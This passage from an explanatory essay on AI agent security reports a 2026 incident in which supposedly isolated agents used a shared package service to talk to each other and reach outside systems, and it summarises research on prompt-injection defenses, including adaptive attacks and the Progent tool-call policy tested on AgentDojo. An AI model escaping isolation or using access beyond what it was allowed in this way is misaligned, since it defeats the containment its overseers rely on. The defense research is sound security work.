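Another objection to enforced separation is that capable agents will find ways around it. In the 2026 incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. They were allowed to use a shared service that supplied software packages, and without direction from any outside attacker, they used it to communicate with one another and reach outside systems. The service had become a trusted party, though no one treated it as one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the isolation was incomplete, because the service could make requests that the agents could not. This is true, but critics could fairly respond that almost any escape looks like incomplete isolation afterwards.

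More practically, Narisetty and colleagues caution that researchers have mostly tested these defenses against fixed sets of attacks. Twelve earlier defenses, which worked on or inside the model, had also looked strong on such tests. When other researchers tailored attacks to each one, the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

The team therefore tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy, with a small Qwen model on part of AgentDojo. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. An attack designed to fool the model that writes Progent's policies did no better, succeeding 2.6 percent of the time. But the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack fell from 45 to 27 percent. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which develops security tools of this kind. They acknowledge that their attack may have been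 weak, and they have not yet tried one that uses only actions the policy already permits.
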